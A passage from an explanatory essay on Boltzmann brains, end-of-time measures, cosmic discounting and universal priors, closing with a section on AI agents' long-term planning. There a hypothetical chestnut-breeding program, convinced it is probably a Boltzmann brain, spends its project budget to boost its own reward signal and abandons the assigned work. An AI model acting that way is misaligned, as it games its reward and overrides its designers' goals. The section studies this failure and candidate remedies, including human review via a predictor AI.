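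They add that one of the causal patch's main successes depends on leaving lives out of the count. The measure predicts that dark energy starts to dominate at about the time observers exist. It makes this prediction because dark energy drives matter out of the patch, so the measure doesn't count most later observers. If it counted them in full, the prediction would fail.

The argument assumes that inflation is eternal, that a purely geometric rule picks out the finite region, and that probabilities are relative frequencies within it. A cutoff that bent around every living thing would avoid the conclusion, but it is unclear whether anyone could define one precisely. Freivogel himself had doubts a year later, writing in *Making predictions in the multiverse* (2011) that predicting an end of time with no obvious physical mechanism "seems wrong", though avoiding it seems to require a radical change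 in how physicists think about measures.

### Sleepers and alarm clocks

The argument grew out of a puzzle that Alan Guth described to Bousso and his co-authors. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (Guth and Vanchurin, 2011) gives a version with two sleepers. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide who sleeps for a minute and who for an hour. Neither sleeper knows the result. When one of them wakes, how confident should he be that he had the short nap?

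A fair coin decides whether the sleeper naps for one minute or one hour, which suggests that on waking he should have a credence of 1/2 that his nap was short. But suppose people run this experiment throughout the multiverse, and the number of experiments grows fourfold every 59 minutes. A one-minute nap can start 59 minutes later than a one-hour nap and still end before the measure's cutoff, so four times as many short naps as long ones end in time. Under this measure, his credence should be 4/5. If he goes back to sleep until just over an hour after the toss, equal numbers of short and long nappers reach that point before the cutoff, and his credence returns to 1/2.

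This makes sense if time can end, because some long sleepers then never wake, and waking up is evidence of a short nap. Olum gives the example of a heart patient who is equally likely to have a minor problem or one that will probably kill her on the operating table. If she wakes up, she should think the problem was probably minor.

Guth and Vanchurin argue that the measure doesn't require an end of time, though they don't rule one out. In their view, a starting state and a rule for each next step are enough to define an infinite multiverse without a cutoff, much as mathematicians define the whole numbers. Every whole number can be doubled, but if the numbers are cut off at 1,000, or at any other even limit, half of them have doubles beyond the cutoff.

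Guth and Vanchurin attribute the sleeper's odds to what they call time-delay bias. Suppose the experimenter writes a report for each sleeper and posts it when he wakes. She writes equal numbers of both kinds, but the short-nap reports arrive earlier, so at any moment more of them have arrived. As with the reordered list of odd and even numbers, the proportions depend on the order of counting. They claim only that this view is consistent, and they concede that a real end of time would have the advantage of explaining why the cutoff gives the right probabilities.

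*Watchers of the multiverse* (2012) finds no clear way to avoid the effect in any existing measure, and *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the paradox as an argument against geometric cutoffs in general.

Olum objects that nobody could plan with credences that change merely because time passes. He imagines a house with two doors, one of them locked. At noon, a measure makes you 99% sure that the front door is unlocked. You know that ten seconds later you will be 99% sure that the back door is the unlocked one, although nobody will touch the locks. At one second past noon a tiger appears, and you are a ten-second run from either door. Olum thinks it makes no sense to run to the front door, which you will be nearly certain is locked when you arrive, or to the back door, which you are nearly certain is locked when you set out.

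If most regions with an open front door were about to end, you should run to the back door. You would probably cease to exist on the way, in which case the tiger wouldn't matter, and if you survived, the back door would be the better choice. Someone can ignore the possibility of being a Boltzmann brain for the same reason, when nothing she does as one would matter.

Under the scale-factor cutoff, the sleeper's odds change by only about 2 parts in 10^14, so nobody will face this problem in practice. Olum's example is an objection to the principle.

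### From a chance of ending to a discount rate

If time does end at the cutoff, a planner can treat it like any other risk of death. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of lasting a time t is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

A reward r at time t then has an expected value of r × e^(−λt). An agent that was certain to survive but discounted later rewards at a constant rate λ would value it the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses this equivalence to interpret discount functions as survival probabilities.

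A 50% chance of ending within 5 billion years would mean a hazard rate of log 2 / (5 × 10^9), or about 1.4 × 10^−10 a year and 1.4 × 10^−8 a century. Bousso and colleagues put the 50% point at 3.3 to 3.7 billion years, which implies a slightly higher rate of about 2 × 10^−10 a year. At that rate, a reward a century away loses about one part in 50 million of its value, which is far too little to matter for retirement planning.

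If a reward is worth L times what the agent gives up for it, the planning horizon is log L / λ. This is about 23 billion years when L is 100 and about 690 billion years when L is 10^60. Only plans on a cosmic scale would lose much of their value. The smallest stars can shine for trillions of years, but a reward a trillion years away would keep only about 1 part in 10^87 of its value.

Even these plans lose much less value if the agent is unsure that time will end. Suppose its credence is 1/2 that time ends at this rate and 1/2 that it never ends. Its chance of surviving to time t is then 1/2 + 1/2 × e^(−λt), which never falls below 1/2, so the reward a trillion years away keeps half its value. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes the general effect, following earlier work by Sozou. If the possible hazard rates have an exponential distribution with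 mean k, the chance of survival is 1/(1 + kt). At t = 10/k this is about 9%, compared with 0.005% for an agent certain that the hazard rate is k.

### The same conversion for vacuum decay

Vacuum decay would end an agent's future just as completely. In *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024) use the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles, to calculate that about 10^−871 bubbles form per billion years in each cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on a side. A bubble can reach us only from inside the cosmological horizon, which encloses several hundred cubic gigaparsecs, so the hazard is about 10^−868 per billion years, or 10^−877 a year.

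The exponent is very uncertain. If the Higgs mass, the top quark mass and the strength of the strong nuclear force were all off by their stated errors in the dangerous direction, it would be nearer −450 than −871. Published lifetimes range from 10^161 years in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) to 10^983 years in *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (2024). *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) reports that some current measurements of the top quark's mass don't rule out a completely stable vacuum. This uncertainty doesn't matter to a planner, because the hazard is effectively zero in every case.

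Undiscovered particles could make the true rate of vacuum decay much higher, so a limit that doesn't depend on the Standard Model is useful. The Earth's long survival can't provide one, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) instead use when the Earth formed, which was about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang and fairly late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 95% confidence that the average time to destruction is over 2.5 billion years.

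*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* objects that this works only for catastrophes that strike at the same rate before and after a planet forms. Vacuum decay could meet that condition, since a bubble would destroy a planet's raw material as surely as the planet itself. The limit also assumes that we are typical observers, which Hartle and Srednicki would dispute.

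The table compares these hazards and the faster decay that Page proposed to avoid Boltzmann brains. According to *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, that decay is more likely than not to happen within 19 billion years.

| Possible ending | Hazard per year | Value lost from a reward 100 years away | Value lost from a reward a billion years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of time, scale-factor cutoff | 2.1 × 10^−10 | 2 × 10^−8 | 19% |
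| End of time, causal patch | 1.9 × 10^−10 | 2 × 10^−8 | 17% |
| Vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom's 95% limit | 4 × 10^−10 | 4 × 10^−8 | 33% |
| Vacuum decay, 50% chance within 19 billion years | 3.6 × 10^−11 | 4 × 10^−9 | 4% |
| Vacuum decay, Standard Model | 10^−877 | 10^−875 | 10^−868 |

### Whether a measure should make anyone impatient

Even if time never ends, a cutoff gives later moments less weight. At any cutoff, the number of your copies who have lived a time t longer than you have is proportional to e^(−λt), where λ is the growth rate of the multiverse. This has the same form as exponential discounting, so Guth and Vanchurin ask whether someone in such a universe must regard the early part of her life as more important than the rest.

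Guth and Vanchurin estimate that weights under the proper-time cutoff fall by a factor of e about every 10^−38 seconds, or e^(10^38) in one second. An agent that discounted its own future at this rate would give so little weight to the next second that it would have no reason even to reach for a glass of water.

This absurd result is inconclusive because the problem could be the proper-time cutoff, which already predicts the wrong temperature for the background radiation. Under the scale-factor cutoff, using the weights to set an agent's patience in the same way would produce a negligible discount of about 2 × 10^−10 a year.

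A better reason to reject the step is that the weights compare different people at one time, while a plan concerns one person over time. In a country whose population doubles every 30 years, there may be twice as many 30-year-olds as 60-year-olds even if nobody dies before 90. A 30-year-old there who saves for her sixties will be alive to spend all of it. Guth and Vanchurin likewise say that the weights don't affect whether they will be alive at 90, and that they can decide for themselves how much to value old age.

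The weights would affect a plan if time really ended at the cutoff, because they would then be chances of survival. But if time really ended at the proper-time cutoff, it would almost certainly have done so within the last second, so anyone who trusts her memory of that second can reject this possibility. The weights could also matter to someone who doesn't know how much time has passed, such as a patient waking from a coma. They would make her more confident that the coma was short, but would give her no reason to care less about next year.

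Finally, an agent might want the largest total for all its copies, counted up to the cutoff. Guth and Vanchurin illustrate this with a bet in which one of the sleepers, Rosencrantz, pays the experimenter $1 on waking if he had the short nap, and she pays him $4 on waking if he had the long one. If the multiverse grows fourfold in 59 minutes, four payments of $1 fall before the cutoff for every payment of $4, so both sides break even in total.

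The experimenter, who stays awake, has an even chance of winning $1 and of losing $4. If she repeats the bet, she loses an average of $1.50 each time, unless a bank will quadruple her money in 59 minutes. Guth and Vanchurin show that one can find the measure's break-even odds for such a bet by assuming that money earns interest at the multiverse's growth rate. They note that a bank paying that rate on Earth would be a Ponzi scheme, but an imaginary bank serving the whole multiverse could pay it, because each year's new deposits would cover what it owed on the old ones.

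An agent that maximized this total would accept the experimenter's side of the bet at any odds slightly better than these, and most of its copies would lose money over their lives. Its patience would also depend on which clock defined the cutoff. Linde and Noorbala regard each clock as legitimate, so the agent would need another reason to prefer one discount rate to another.

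## Universal priors and the cost of locating an observer

Most of the calculations so far count observers, so their results depend on a cutoff, a clock or a reference class. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, assigns weights to descriptions instead. It conflicts with a step in Builes's argument for giving identical observers equal credence. He holds that no position in a world can be simpler than another, but some observers take much less information to locate than others.

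### Weighing programs

Suppose a computer runs whatever program you type, and you choose each bit, a 0 or a 1, by tossing a coin. The chance of typing a particular 3-bit program is 1/8, and the chance of typing a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. The universal prior of some data x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p).

The sum runs over every program p that produces x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The computer must be universal, meaning it can run any other computer's programs if first given a translator.

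Data with a pattern have a much higher prior than data without one. A short program can print a million zeros or the first million binary digits of π, but a typical record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than a million bits. The predicted probability that y follows x is roughly M(xy)/M(x), where xy is x followed by y. After a long run of 1s, another 1 is very probable, because "print 1s forever" is shorter than "print exactly 8,317 1s and then a 0".

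Let x be everything one observer has seen and remembers. A program could list x directly, but that would take an enormous number of bits. A program that computes a world's history from its laws and starting conditions is usually shorter. But that history covers the whole world, so the program needs a second part that finds the observer and outputs only x.

The second part can be the longer one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives the example of Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. A short program can print the whole library, but directions to a particular book are usually as long as the book itself.

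### Why numbers alone no longer decide

Suppose a world contains N brains with exactly your data, and a rule of c bits puts them in order. To pick out one brain, a program must also give its position in the list. That takes 3 bits if there are 8 brains, and about log2 N bits in general. If the program for the world has K bits, each brain has a weight of

2^−(K + c + log2 N) = 2^−(K + c) / N.

Together, all N brains have weight 2^−(K + c), the same as a single brain would have on its own. Locating each brain takes about 299 extra bits if there are 10^90 of them, and about 1.4 × 10^122 extra bits if there are e^(10^122), as in Carroll's universe B, but in both cases their total weight is about that of one brain.

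This leaves out a few extra bits that the program needs to mark where the number ends. One simple code writes the number in binary and puts a 0 in front for every digit after the first, so 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes 010 and 5 becomes 00101. The first brain on the list gets 1/2 of the weight, the next two get 1/8 each, the next four get 1/32 each, and so on. The groups add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which never exceeds 1, so even an infinite list has a finite total without any cutoff. The order still matters, because the first brain gets half of the weight.

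An online post, *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability*, applies the idea to two possible universes. The simpler one contains one copy of your experiences. The other has laws that take 20 more bits to write down, but contains 10^100 copies. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each universe by its number of copies, which makes the second about 10^94 times more probable. Under the universal prior, the copies together count as roughly one. If they are no easier to find than the single copy, the first universe is about a million (2^20) times more probable.

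This does not yet show that you are an ordinary observer. If the rules for finding Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers were equally long, and equally likely to lead to your data, the two groups would have equal weight. Your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should then be 1/2, which is much better than odds of 10^90 to 1 but still high. Each extra bit in the rule for Boltzmann brains would halve their weight, so ten extra bits would reduce the odds that you are one to about 1 in 1,000.

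### The price of an ordinary observer

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, judges a physical theory partly by how much information is needed to locate an observer in it. Like the Library of Babel, a universe in which everything happens somewhere contains our world, but a theory of that universe predicts nothing until someone specifies where we are. Hutter calls such a theory a "theory of nothing", and compares one example, an endless random string, to a universe of Boltzmann brains.

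A complete theory therefore consists of a program q for the world and a program s for the observer. Among the pairs that reproduce everything you have observed, Hutter recommends the one with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s).

If the theory leaves some events to chance, the bits needed to record how they turned out count too.

Locating an ordinary observer takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun from a list ordered by age takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would need about 160,000 bits, or perhaps a tenth of that at its shortest. Locating a person would add less than 1% to either length.

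The online post objects that scientists don't usually count it against a theory that it predicts many stars, but this approach needs about 20 more bits to locate an observer in a universe with a million times more stars. Hutter considers such additions tiny compared with what large-universe theories gain in predictive power. But if two theories predict equally well, 20 extra bits favour the smaller universe by a factor of a million, unless the larger one also contains more observers with your data. A commenter adds that if the many-worlds interpretation is right, specifying which branch you are in takes far more bits than specifying where and when you are.

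Hutter also gives a reason to expect short descriptions to be true. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some great length. Bits added after the end of a program don't change what it does. Of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, 128 begin with a given 3-bit program and only 8 with a given 7-bit program, so we are 16 times more likely to be in the universe of the shorter one. This argument applies a form of typicality to programs instead of observers, and someone who rejects typicality could reject it too.

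### One planet-dweller and 10^90 Boltzmann brains

In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) applies the universal prior directly to Boltzmann brains. He imagines a universe with one ordinary observer, Bob, who has lived a rich life on a planet, and 10^90 fluctuations that exactly match Bob's present state x, including his memories. Each fluctuation will have a strange, disordered experience and then disappear. If we simply count observers, someone in state x should expect disorder by odds of 10^90 to 1.

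In algorithmic idealism, Müller's theory that you are a pattern of information and not any particular body, the only question is which experience comes next. The answer depends on the rules that could read state x out of the universe. Rule j counts in proportion to

2^−K(j) × m_j(x),

where K(j) is the length of its description and m_j(x) is the probability that it produces x. A rule therefore needs to be short and also likely to give Bob's exact memories.

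Müller considers two rules for finding the brains. The first searches the universe for a record of any observer, then for further records that continue it. This rule is short and almost always finds fluctuations, but it has almost no chance of producing x. The second searches for a fluctuation in state x. It is certain to produce x, but it is very long because it must contain a full description of x.

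The table compares these rules using invented numbers. Bob's state has 1,000 bits, and the regular history of his planet determines all but 100 of them. The last row adds a rule that is harder to dismiss.

| Rule | Length in bits | Chance of producing x | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Bob on his planet | 50 | 2^−100 | 2^−150 |
| Search for any fluctuation | 50 | 2^−1000 | 2^−1050 |
| Search for a fluctuation in state x, listing x in full | 1,050 | 1 | 2^−1050 |
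| Follow Bob until now, then switch to a matching fluctuation | 90 | 2^−100 | 2^−190 |

The last rule doesn't need to list Bob's memories because it gets them from Bob. Its extra 40 bits encode the instruction to switch and when to do it. Picking out one tenth of a second in a life of 100 years takes about 35 bits, so 40 is a low estimate. With these numbers, the chance of a switch at any given moment is about 2^−40, or one in a trillion, which is far larger than the e^(−10^122) that appears in calculations based on counting.

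The number of Boltzmann brains doesn't affect this chance, since 10^90 matching fluctuations weigh about as much as one. The chance would hardly change if the universe contained no Boltzmann brains, because "follow Bob until now, then produce random bits" is about as short a description. A sudden dissolution is one more way for a pattern to break, like the Sun failing to rise tomorrow. This supports Müller's conclusion that cosmologists can't reject a model for containing too many Boltzmann brains.

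The simplicity of what comes next also matters, but indirectly. Disordered experiences are improbable as a group because any program that produces Bob's orderly past and then disorder needs extra bits to specify the switch. Their individual complexity isn't enough to explain this, because although a particular disordered experience of 100 bits has no short description and is extremely improbable, there are nearly 2^100 of them, and together they could still be likely.

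Someone watching one of the 10^90 brains from outside would see it fall apart, although according to the theory an observer in its state should expect life to go on as usual. Müller calls such a brain a probabilistic zombie, because what others see happen to it doesn't match the probabilities that apply from its own point of view.

### A Boltzmann brain problem without Boltzmann brains

In September 2026, Aram Ebtekar, Hutter and Danica Sutherland argued in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the problem is a kind of No Free Lunch theorem and doesn't come from cosmology. These theorems show that no learning method does better than guessing when averaged over all possible patterns.

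Their example is an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But 19^16 functions fit the three known values, and exactly 19^15 of them give each possible answer for 0. Someone who considers all functions equally likely must therefore give every answer a chance of 1/19. The past success of simple guesses doesn't help, because the theorem applies equally to the pattern of which guesses work.

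A maximum-entropy prior treats all possibilities as equally likely. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner with such a prior has to reason like a Boltzmann brain even if the universe contains none. They make the argument four times, giving the learner more help each time.

At first the learner knows nothing and treats every sequence of observations as equally likely. Her past observations therefore don't affect what she expects next. If each observation is a single bit, a pattern has a 1 in 1,024 chance of continuing for ten more observations, however long it has lasted, so she should expect the order around her to break down immediately.

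In the next case, she knows the laws of physics but not the state of the universe. Wolpert and co-authors have objected that a Boltzmann brain could not have learned these laws, so Ebtekar and colleagues assume this knowledge. If she treats every state as equally likely, her beliefs match the universe's final equilibrium, known as heat death. Her uncertainty is at its maximum and the second law keeps it there, so she can't infer anything useful about her surroundings.

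In the third version, she can even choose the laws, as long as entropy never decreases. She might try to design a device that copies her surroundings into her memory. Suppose the memory and the surroundings are one bit each, which gives four equally likely combinations. Copying would turn both "memory 0, surroundings 0" and "memory 1, surroundings 0" into "memory 0, surroundings 0". Merging two states into one lowers the entropy, so copying is possible only if the entropy can go somewhere else, and she knows of no such place. The remaining operations only rearrange the four combinations, which stay equally likely, so her memory never helps her guess what her surroundings are.

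Finally, she has 1 GB of memory whose contents she knows, most of it zeros. She can now record things, because copying onto a known 0 doesn't merge any states. But the second law ensures that her beliefs never get more than 1 GB away from heat death, which is less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, that much order could provide about 2 × 10^−11 joules of work, enough to lift a microgram of dust about two millimetres.

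People normally infer a lot from little data, such as a whole mountain from a photograph of a few megabytes. A learner with a maximum-entropy prior would infer only the weakest connection with the outside world that explains the photograph, so it would not infer the mountain.

The four versions make a strong case that learning requires a prior that favours some possibilities over others, but they don't show that it has to be the universal prior. Albert's Past Hypothesis also abandons the maximum-entropy prior, but it doesn't solve Carroll's problem with universe B, which the four versions don't address. The claim that the number of Boltzmann brains is irrelevant depends on the argument about the cost of locating them.

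### McQueen's objections

In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen's main objection to algorithmic idealism is that it doesn't make clear what its probabilities are probabilities of. The theory gives the chance that an observer in state x will next be in state y, but it doesn't explain what passes from one state to the other. McQueen considers two accounts of the self that the philosopher Derek Parfit compared.

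On one account, a self is a separate thing, like a soul, that jumps from state to state. There would then be a definite number of selves, and one could again ask how many are in Boltzmann brains. If you were talking to a relative whose self happened to make the improbable jump to a disintegrating brain, you would see your relative carry on as usual. McQueen asks who, or what, you would then be talking to.

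On the other account, a self is only a bundle of connected states. McQueen argues that these connections depend on continuity in space and time, which Müller's states don't have. Similar content isn't enough to connect them either, because your present state is closely related to one in which you read the next sentence, one in which you reread this one, and one in which you stop reading. If the most probable next state were yours by definition, nothing improbable could ever happen to you.

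Müller replies that the theory needs only states, not selves. Suppose a machine copies Alice, shows the two copies different things, copies each of them again, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 people who remember being Alice, and all of them are conscious. The probabilities describe what Alice should expect at the start, even though no outside observer could determine which outcome "really" happened to her. He compares this to quantum theory, whose probabilities physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

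Physicists can test quantum probabilities, however, by repeating an experiment many times and comparing the records. Müller admits that his theory generally can't be tested this way and that the meaning of its probabilities needs more work.

Müller answers McQueen's other objection, that a Boltzmann brain's state might already contain signs of its coming disintegration, with a formula for how much information two systems A and B contain about each other:

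I(A : B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB),

where S is entropy. Two coins tossed separately have an entropy of 1 bit each and 2 bits together, so I is 0 and seeing one doesn't help anyone guess the other. If someone sets the second coin to match the first, the pair has only 1 bit of entropy, and I is 1. Most fluctuations that contain a given brain state have nearly the highest entropy that state allows. The information shared between the brain and its surroundings is then close to zero, so most Boltzmann brains contain no warning of what is about to happen.

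This reply doesn't cover every brain. Müller accepts that if the unconscious part of a brain's state contains such signs, disintegration could be likely. An observer who knows only the conscious part of her state can't tell whether she is in that situation. To estimate the chance that she is, she has to weigh the possible unconscious parts. If she does so by considering what most Boltzmann brains are like, she returns to the counting that the theory was supposed to replace. Müller concedes that his theory still has to explain how an observer who knows only part of her state should make predictions.

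### Which computer, and whether anyone can run it

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If one computer needs a 1,000-bit translator to run another's programs, the weights the two assign can differ by a factor of up to 2^1000, or about 10^301. This factor doesn't grow with the amount of data, so enough data outweighs it. But 2^1000 is far larger than the factor of a trillion that separated Bob from the matching fluctuations.

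One could even design a universal computer with a one-bit command for "switch to a matching fluctuation now", which would make dissolving about as probable as carrying on. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a general result that a suitable choice of computer can give any probabilities to data of a fixed finite length. So we can't use the universal prior to refute someone who starts from a sufficiently strange computer.

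Müller's solution is to accept only predictions that hold for every universal computer, provided the choice of computer stays fixed as data accumulate. These are mainly predictions about states that contain a large amount of information. He does not define "large" exactly, and compares this to physicists' calculations that are valid only when some quantity is "small". The lack of an exact definition matters more for him than for Hutter, because he treats the probabilities as a law of nature and not just as a guide to belief.

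Ebtekar and colleagues measure length from the learner's "information vantage point" instead of seeking an absolute standard of simplicity. This vantage point includes every language, library and record available to her. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy can specify it by its title. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another method can do much better than the universal prior from this vantage point only if its program contains information about the data that the learner lacked.

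The proof applies to any data, including a Boltzmann brain's, and it doesn't require the learner's memories to be true. A method that always expects chaos would do better for a brain about to dissolve, but only by roughly the length of the method's instructions. This guarantee is good for someone with a long future, but for a brain with only a second left, the permitted error could cover everything it has yet to experience.

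Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly, whichever computer they choose. That would require knowing which programs will eventually produce the data and which will run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine this. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach the true value from below, but nobody can tell how close they are. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore treat the prior as an ideal that real learners can only approximate. Müller's theory doesn't require anyone to calculate the prior, because under the theory the probabilities hold whether or not anyone knows them.

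Anyone can show that a rule is short by writing it down, but no general method can show that there isn't a shorter one. There may therefore be no way to exclude a rule that picks out fluctuations in far fewer bits than anyone expects. This is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know how confident she can be that her life will go on as usual.

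## Ways to design an agent whose long-term plans survive the argument

Suppose a program learns cosmology while managing a 50-year project to breed blight-resistant chestnut trees. It always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and finishing the project is worth 100 units to it. It can also spend the project's budget to immediately raise its reward signal, a number its designers built it to value, by 1 unit.

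The program's planning could collapse in three steps. At first it gives equal credence to universe A, which has no Boltzmann brains, and universe B, which is full of them. New astronomical data then favour B by 999 to 1, so its credence in B rises to 99.9%. Next, a belief rule that gives equal credence to being any observer with the same data makes it about 99.9% sure that it is a Boltzmann brain, here a processor and some memory that formed by chance. Finally, it compares the project with the immediate reward. Only an ordinary program will still be running in 50 years, so the project's expected value is now 0.001 × 100, or 0.1. The immediate reward is worth 1 either way, provided a Boltzmann brain lasts long enough to receive it. The program therefore spends the budget, which ends the project even if the program is ordinary.

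If only one Boltzmann brain in 100 lasted long enough, the immediate reward would be worth about 0.011 and the agent would continue the project. Assuming that they all last long enough makes the test of each remedy harder.

The program treats its telescope data as accurate in the first step and as probably random in the second. A person might notice the conflict, but software may not detect it if separate components handle cosmology, self-location and planning, and the self-location result is never sent back to the cosmology component.

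Most of the possible remedies come from debates about what people should believe or how they should choose. Few writers have applied them to Boltzmann brains and artificial agents together, so any account of their effects on the chestnut program is an extrapolation.

### Who chooses an AI's prior

Designers of an advanced AI have to decide how its beliefs will change, including "what priors and anthropic principles" it uses. *Superintelligence 25*, a page from an online reading group, discusses the list of design choices in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that includes this question. An anthropic principle here is a rule for how confident an agent should be about which observer it is, or where and when it exists, such as the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or the self-indication assumption (SIA).

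The page also describes a disagreement about how much people must settle before anyone creates human-level AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that decision theory doesn't need to be sorted out first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on problems that it thinks people can't safely delegate to an AI. The chestnut program suggests a reason for caution, because once it expects to vanish within a second, it has little reason to spend time repairing its own belief rule.

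Designers can't leave the whole choice to experience either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* extends its No Free Lunch argument to natural selection. In its example, each creature in an infinite population follows a fixed rule and dies when the rule gives a wrong answer. If every possible rule was equally common at the start, the survivors do no better than chance on the next question. So a learner needs some initial bias, whether or not its designers choose one deliberately.

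Designers could choose the wrong remedy. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, an online essay, traces decision theory from early studies of gambling to expected utility and the universal prior, then says that both are probably wrong or incomplete. This risk of error is a reason to prefer remedies that people can later revise.

The program may not need a correct cosmology. A commenter in the reading group points out that many living things thrive with very poor models of the world. Bostrom also considers having a separate AI predict what the main one will do, so that people can check its decisions before it acts. The prediction might show, for example, that the chestnut program would abandon its trees after reading about de Sitter space. According to the reading-group page, people could review an AI's decisions this way only while there was plenty of human labour for each AI.

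### Changing what the agent believes

The most direct remedy is to assign a near-zero prior, as Carroll proposes, to any theory that undermines its own evidence. If the chestnut program starts with a credence of 10^−30 in universe B, the new data raise that credence only to about 10^−27. The project is still worth almost exactly 100, so it continues.

But the program is now sure, before anyone has checked, that something prevents Boltzmann brains from dominating. Perhaps dark energy fades, the vacuum decays or brains can't form. This hardly matters for growing trees, but a program that planned physics research would place little value on an experiment whose result it thought it already knew. The evidence would have to favour universe B by 10^30 to 1 to bring it back to even odds, and a prior of exactly zero would rule it out permanently.

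The rule could also encourage strange plans. The chestnut program could build a version of Elga's nuclear-war machine that creates countless deceived minds if the trees die. Futures with dead trees would then contain mostly deceived minds, so the rule would give them a prior near zero. If the program judges an act by how probable each outcome is given that act, it would rate the machine as highly effective protection against blight.

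Maggiani's proposal suggests a milder version, in which the program trusts a cosmological model only over the range where people have tested it. Suppose it accepts the standard model's account of the past but assigns 1% credence to the endless future full of Boltzmann brains. The project is then worth about 99. Future evidence can still change these credences, but the designers need some way to decide where each theory's range ends.

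Another remedy is to keep the cosmology and change the rule for self-locating credence. Under Srednicki and Hartle's rule, the program gives no credence to being a Boltzmann brain, so the project is worth 100 even if the program is certain of universe B. Carroll objected that observers can't check whether they are ordinary. His objection matters more for software, because developers can restore a program from a backup, edit its records or run it in a simulated world. If the designers extended the rule to every kind of false memory, the program could never suspect that any of this had happened.

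A program could instead ignore how many observers have each experience. In the earlier example of the red and green rooms, it would then learn nothing about the coin from waking up in a red room, because someone wakes up in a red room either way. In *Forcing Anthropics*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who holds this view and says he wouldn't program a computer to update on the number of observers.

Yudkowsky replies that this person has no defence against the hypothesis that a random process generates every possible experience. Almost all of those experiences would be disordered, but under a rule that ignores numbers, this doesn't count against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis takes 10 fewer bits to describe than an orderly universe, its prior odds are 1,024 to 1, and no amount of observed order will reduce them. A friend could correctly predict every second that the sky won't turn into green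 pumpkins without lowering the probability the program assigns to chaos being about to begin. The project would be worth about 0.1, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve. Yudkowsky finds this conclusion too unpalatable to accept, but admits that he can't answer it without poorly defined ideas such as the "amount of real processes".

An agent's belief rules can also let other people exploit it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that Sleeping Beauty can be led into a sure loss, known as a Dutch book, if she uses causal decision theory and has a credence of 1/2 in heads when she wakes. For example, on Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $16 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening she accepts another that wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. By her credences, she expects to gain 50 cents on each bet. But she loses $4 however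 the coin lands, because on heads she loses $15 and wins $11, and on tails she wins $16 but loses $10 at each of two awakenings.

According to the paper, such assumptions will probably affect an AI's behaviour only in rare circumstances, because the AI must first believe there may be several instances of it. In universe B, however, cosmology leads the AI to believe this, and the belief applies to every decision it makes.

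Pittard argues that evidence for huge numbers of Boltzmann brains can pose a serious sceptical problem even if it gives nobody reason to assign significant credence to being one. If he is right, giving the program a low credence in being a Boltzmann brain could preserve its plans without establishing that its reasons for trusting its records are sound.

The universal prior changes the program's beliefs by giving lower probability to observers that take more information to locate. A commenter on *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* thinks this solves the problem, because a Boltzmann brain takes many more bits to locate than a human in an orderly environment on Earth. Even if the two were equally easy to locate, the program's credence that it was a Boltzmann brain would be about 1/2, and the project would be worth about 50, still far more than the immediate reward.

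If switching from an ordinary observer to a matching fluctuation takes 40 extra bits, as in the earlier example with Bob, the chance of dissolving in any given tenth of a second is about 2^−40. Fifty years contain about 1.6 × 10^10 tenths of a second, so the chance of dissolving before the project ends is about 1.4%. The project is still worth about 98.6.

These numbers depend on the programming language, and nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites preliminary evidence that the most advanced AI systems already roughly approximate it. If so, those systems may have some of this protection without anyone having designed it. But the paper also names several critics who dispute that the universal prior is the right standard for inductive reasoning.

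### Changing what the agent values

An agent can keep a high credence that it is a Boltzmann brain and still plan ahead if it doesn't value anything it could achieve as one. Suppose the program values only living chestnut trees, not its reward signal. At a credence of 99.9%, the project has an expected value of 0.1 and the immediate reward has a value of 0, so the program continues the project.

The anonymous online essay *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* applies this reasoning to AI. The author expects any AI to include a rule for ignoring cases where its actions make no difference, and concludes that AIs are in no danger of having "existential Boltzmann crises".

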